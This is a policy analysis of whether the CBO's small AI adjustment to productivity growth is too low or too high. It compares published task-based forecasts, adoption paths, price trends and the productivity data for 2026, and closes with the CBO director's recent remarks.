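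According to CSIS, CBO's rule for productivity implies that each sustained change of 0.1 percentage point in annual growth changes deficits by roughly $300 billion over ten years. CBO's AI adjustment is also 0.1 point, so if AI adds nothing and the rest of the forecast holds, deficits over the decade will be about $300 billion larger, or a little over 1 percent of the projected total. If AI adds 0.2 point a year instead, they will be smaller by about the same amount. Changes in spending can have a much larger effect. In its reply to Senator Grassley, CBO estimated that holding spending other than interest to its 1970–2019 average share of GDP would reduce deficits over the same decade by $5.6 trillion, nearly nineteen times as much.

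## 2026: is the estimate too low or too high?

CBO's estimate of 0.1 percentage point, or about 1 percent of GDP by 2036, is near the bottom of published estimates. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) lists estimates of AI's effect on GDP from about 1 percent to more than 45 percent, most of them over eight to ten years. Two of the best-known forecasts, both from 2024, differ by a factor of ten even though they use the same formula.

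### Why forecasts differ

Daron Acemoglu published the formula in 2024, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used it the same year:

gain in TFP = share of GDP from exposed tasks × share of those tasks worth automating × cost saving on each × labor's share of the cost

An exposed task is one that AI could do, or mostly do. The second factor removes tasks where AI would work but cost more than it saves. Labor's share comes in because the savings are savings on labor, which is only part of what a task costs. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out both sets of inputs:

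- Acemoglu: 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66 percent over ten years
- Aghion and Bunel: 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 ≈ 0.068, or 6.8 percent over ten years

Acemoglu's estimate is about 0.07 percentage point a year, and Aghion and Bunel's is about 0.68. Aghion and Bunel assume that three times as much work is exposed to AI, that about twice the share of that work is worth automating, and that the cost saving is one and a half times as large. None of these differences is unreasonable alone, but multiplied together they make the second estimate about ten times the first.

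Acemoglu's formula covers all of GDP, whereas CBO's 0.1 point applies only to the nonfarm business sector, as *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) confirms. As calculated earlier, CBO's estimate is equivalent to about 0.075 point a year for the whole economy, which is nearly the same as Acemoglu's figure and a ninth of Aghion and Bunel's.

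Even the exposure figure depends on a judgment call. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a September 2025 study for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, Arnon puts exposure at 40 percent, starting from the same classification of tasks as Acemoglu. That classification sorts tasks by how much of the work AI could do, and one category runs from 50 to 90 percent. Acemoglu read that category's score of 0.5 as meaning that AI could do half the work, and left the category out, but Arnon included it. Putting Arnon's 40 percent into Acemoglu's formula, with nothing else changed, doubles the result to about 0.13 point a year.

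### Adding an adoption path

The formula gives a total gain but not its timing. Acemoglu spreads the total over ten years to get an annual figure. Arnon instead multiplies the gain by an adoption rate, and bases the timeline on earlier technologies such as the commercial web and cloud computing. Typically, 40 to 50 percent of workers used such technologies at work by the end of the first decade, and growth slowed after that.

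AI's estimated contribution to TFP growth rises from 0.01 percentage point in 2025 to 0.09 point in 2027 and 0.18 point in 2030. It peaks at about 0.2 point in 2032, then falls to about 0.1 point by the end of the 2030s as firms run out of profitable new uses. A little under 0.04 point remains permanently, because the industries most exposed to AI also have faster productivity growth and come to make up more of the economy. AI raises TFP by 1.5 percent by 2035, an average of 0.15 point a year, which is twice CBO's figure.

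Arnon also assumes that AI improves. At the start, AI affects a little under 10 percent of GDP and saves 25 percent of labor costs in that part of the economy. Over the following decades, the affected share of GDP rises to about 15 percent and the savings to about 40 percent. If labor's share is 0.57, as in Aghion and Bunel, the starting inputs give a gain of about 1.3 percent once adoption is complete, and the later inputs give about 3.4 percent. More than half of the long-run gain therefore depends on better AI and on the growth of exposed industries.

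CBO's forecast of 0.075 percentage point a year comes to 0.75 percent over ten years, a bit more than half of the 1.3 percent. So the forecast is about what the AI of 2025 would add, without improvements, when adoption is somewhat more than half complete. CBO has not said that it reasoned this way, but the result fits its remark that it expects gains from applications "currently in production".

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, September 2026), a newer working paper from the Anthropic Institute, considers what would happen if AI improved much faster. It models modest, substantial and extreme change up to 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15 percent a year. The scenarios are meant for comparison and have no probabilities attached. The MIT Stone Center converted their TFP gains to annual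 rates, so they can be compared with the other estimates.

| Forecast or scenario | Period | Added to annual TFP growth, whole economy | Multiple of CBO's figure |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Acemoglu | 10 years | 0.07 points | 0.9 |
| CBO, converted | 2026–2036 | 0.075 points | 1 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 6 years, to 2030 | 0.12 points | 1.6 |
| Arnon, average | 10 years, to 2035 | 0.15 points | 2 |
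| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 6 years, to 2030 | 0.51 points | 7 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 10 years | 0.68 points | 9 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 6 years, to 2030 | 2.10 points | 28 |

Because of rounding, CBO's converted figure at the top of the table could be anywhere from roughly 0.04 to 0.11 point, so it isn't meaningfully different from Acemoglu's and is not far below the modest scenario.

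### The case for a larger number

Douglas Elmendorf, the former CBO director, favors a larger AI boost than CBO's but did not tell The Center Square how much larger. His paper with Karen Dynan and Louise Sheiner suggests what sizes he takes seriously, though the three economists decline to assign probabilities to their scenarios. In three of the four scenarios, AI raises annual TFP growth in the nonfarm business sector by 0.5 percentage point beyond what CBO already assumes, and in the fourth by a full point. The half-point increase directly adds about 0.38 point to GDP growth. With more investment and other adjustments, it leaves GDP about 5 percent higher after a decade and 16 percent higher after three decades. The economists also note that CBO has not published a figure for AI's effect after the first ten years.

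They also take seriously the possibility that the estimate is too high. Public resistance could slow AI's spread, and they cite a Pew survey in which 50 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, while only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. AI's contribution could also replace a fading contribution from something else. Output per person has grown at a fairly steady rate for 150 years, even as several major technologies arrived, which fits CBO's suggestion that AI might merely keep innovation at its recent pace.

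The White House forecasts much faster growth than CBO does, but it doesn't estimate how much of that growth would come from AI. To reach growth of 3.0 percent a year, *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* assumes that output per hour in the nonfarm business sector will grow by 2.9 percent a year, compared with 2.1 percent from 1953 to 2019. The administration credits tax cuts, which it expects to increase capital per worker, and deregulation. A single sentence adds that increasing use of AI is "widely expected to boost productivity growth". The White House does not divide the extra 0.8 percentage point among the three causes, so someone who was optimistic enough about tax cuts and deregulation could accept both its growth rate and CBO's estimate for AI.

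In January, the administration's Council of Economic Advisers calculated that AI-related investment had raised GDP at an annualized rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025, and concluded that this seemed to rule out the lowest estimates of AI's effect. The calculation doesn't rule them out, because Acemoglu's estimate and CBO's estimate of 0.1 percentage point cover later productivity gains, not spending on data centers.

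Falling prices are a better reason to expect a larger effect. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a September summary of work at the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell about 13-fold a year, four times faster than the price of DNA sequencing, six times faster than computing power, 18 times faster than lithium batteries and 54 times faster than electricity in the century up to 1973. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

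The effect of cheaper AI on a productivity forecast depends on which part of the formula it enters. Suppose AI saves $25 of labor on a task and costs $1 to run. A 13-fold price cut raises the net saving only from $24 to $24.92. But if running the AI costs $40, the same cut lowers the cost to about $3 and makes the task worth automating. Cheaper AI therefore raises the forecast mostly through the second factor, the share of exposed tasks worth automating. Acemoglu and Arnon both set that share at 23 percent, which Arnon takes from 2024 research by Svanberg and colleagues. If every exposed task became worth automating, Acemoglu's estimate would rise from 0.07 to about 0.29 point a year, nearly four times CBO's figure.

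That is an upper limit for this channel. Firms also pay to connect AI to their systems, check its work and retrain their staff, and there is no reason to expect those costs to fall 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. They also find that the cost of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. To reach Aghion and Bunel's 0.68, AI would have to handle more kinds of tasks and save more on each, which depends on how capable it is. Most of the studies behind Arnon's 25 percent saving tested tools such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GitHub Copilot. AI in late 2026 can do far more, so I expect the inputs for both the range of tasks and the saving on each to be too low for a forecast that runs to 2036.

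### The case that the recent pickup has little to do with AI

US labor productivity grew by about 1.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4 percent a year since 2022. Philip Luck, an economist at CSIS, argued in July 2026 that the speedup comes mostly from firms shedding workers they had kept on through 2020 and 2021 while waiting for demand to recover. Such a gain does not require new technology, and it ends once those surplus workers are gone.

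Luck first separates output growth into contributions from labor, capital and TFP. Annual growth in labor input was about 1.3 percentage points lower through 2025 than in 2013–2019, while output growth barely changed. Growth in capital input also fell, which is hard to reconcile with heavy investment in labor-saving technology. In his accounting, the labor slowdown explains slightly more than the whole pickup in TFP, so technology's contribution is slightly negative. He contrasts this with the internet boom, when output growth rose from its usual 3 percent a year to about 5 percent between 1995 and 2000.

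The accounting alone can't settle the matter, because labor-saving technology would also let firms produce the same output with fewer hours. Lower immigration can reduce hours too, without firms shedding labor they had been hoarding. The White House reports that net immigration fell from 228,000 a month in the year beginning July 2023 to 27,000 a month two years later. At an April meeting of the New York Fed's economic advisory panel, Paula Campbell Roberts gave a nearly opposite account of the pickup, crediting large increases in capital spending, partly on AI, and modest gains in TFP (New York Fed 2026).

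Luck's comparison of industries is stronger evidence. If AI had caused the pickup, the industries most exposed to it should have gained the most. He tried six measures of exposure, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None predicted which industries cut back on labor after 2022 or where productivity sped up through 2024. How much surplus labor an industry had kept through 2021 did predict the cutbacks, even when he controlled for each AI measure.

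But the industry productivity data end in 2024, when only about one firm in twenty used AI to produce goods and services. Arnon, who expects twice as much from AI as CBO does, puts its contribution at 0.01 point even in 2025, so both he and CBO would predict Luck's result. Luck claims only to rule out effects large enough to move whole industries by 2024, and acknowledges that AI could be having effects within firms that aggregate data don't yet show. His result is a good argument against crediting AI with the recent boom, but CBO's AI adjustment concerns the next decade and doesn't require AI to have contributed to that boom.

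Luck also cites a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. On this measure, TFP grew by 0.07 percent over the four quarters ending in the first quarter of 2026, while labor productivity grew by roughly 2.5 percent. The 0.07 matches Acemoglu's figure only by coincidence, since it covers TFP growth from every cause, not just AI. One year of this estimate is weak evidence of a trend, but if growth stayed that low, it would be a much bigger problem for CBO's overall projection of 1.1 percent TFP growth than for the 0.1 point that CBO attributes to AI.

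### What the 2026 data can tell us

AI use has spread since 2024, but estimates of how far differ. Allen's figure of 18 percent of firms at the end of 2025 comes from Census Bureau data, and Gowder, summarizing the same work, adds that over 20 percent expected to use AI in the first half of 2026. The American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, in which 69 percent of businesses reported using AI. The executives probably work at larger companies on average, whereas the Census figure includes many small firms.

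*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of executives at US firms, called AI adoption "widespread but shallow". The executives reported gains and expected larger ones, but the measured gains were smaller than the ones they perceived. The gains also seemed to come more from innovation and higher demand than from cutting costs. The task-based formula counts only cost savings, so if this pattern holds, the formula leaves out the main way firms are benefiting. Arnon lists new products and effects on innovation among the things his projections omit.

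Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, conclude that AI's effects on aggregate productivity appear small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They still think large and lasting productivity effects are likely. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, so it misses the second half of a fast-moving year. A July note from the Federal Reserve (2026) likewise finds limited signs of broad change in output and labor data.

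Others at the Fed are waiting for clearer evidence. San Francisco Fed president Mary Daly said that companies report they haven't seen productivity gains yet, according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026). In a World Economic Forum survey cited in the same article, economists expected notable gains in most sectors to take another two years, longer than they had expected in January. In the St. Louis Fed's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, the bank's president, Alberto Musalem, pointed to research showing higher productivity in occupations where AI use has become more common, but found it unclear whether national productivity growth had risen sustainably. The economist Alex Imas is more convinced, writing in March in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that large upward revisions to the aggregate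 data were showing signs of AI gains.

None of this can refute CBO's forecast, because an effect of 0.1 point is too small to see. Suppose TFP growth bounces around its average by about 1 percentage point from year to year, for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. The uncertainty in an average over n years is then 1/√n. For an effect to stand out at twice that uncertainty, one needs

n = (2 / size of the effect)²

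years of data. An effect of 0.1 point takes 400 years. Half a point takes 16 years, and 2 points takes one. The 1 point of noise is an assumption, and industry data would speed things up, but the lesson survives reasonable changes to it. National productivity data could soon expose a forecast like the extreme scenario as wrong. They can't distinguish CBO's estimate from zero, or from Arnon's, within the decade that CBO is forecasting.

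Timing makes the current data even less informative. Arnon's path implies a contribution of only about 0.05 point in 2026. The Council of Economic Advisers similarly warns that TFP is not a leading indicator of AI's impact, since much of the productivity gain of the 1990s came from investments made in the 1970s and 1980s. Weak productivity growth in 2026 is therefore evidence against the claim that the boom had already arrived, but it is little guide to 2032. Because people who expect large gains can always say they are still coming, the better tests for now are whether firms use AI more intensively and whether productivity starts to grow faster in the most exposed industries than in others.

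### What CBO plans to do next

CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, spoke about the estimate at a Minneapolis Fed conference on October 8, 2026. *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone* (Ma, 2026) reports that Minneapolis Fed president Neel Kashkari asked him whether AI could supercharge growth. Swagel replied that CBO has detected an increase in TFP. He said that CBO's next economic forecast, due in early 2027, will incorporate its views on AI and that future growth will be stronger.

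Swagel didn't give the size of the increase, and in the report he doesn't attribute it to AI. The increase is also hard to reconcile with the San Francisco Fed's 0.07 percent, although CBO may be looking at a longer period, later data or a different measure. If CBO raises its projection by making a larger adjustment for AI, it could count some of the gain twice, because the 25-year average already includes the faster recent growth, and AI may have caused part of that growth. If Luck is right that the growth was temporary, CBO would need to exclude it from the trend.

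Swagel doubted that faster growth would be enough to stabilize federal debt, because it also pushes up interest rates and raises wages, which increases Social Security benefits. He roughly estimated that real GDP would have to grow by 5 to 6 percent a year, compared with 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Replacing CBO's AI figure with Aghion and Bunel's would raise the agency's projected growth from 1.8 percent a year to about 2.4 percent, or about 2.8 percent once investment had fully responded.
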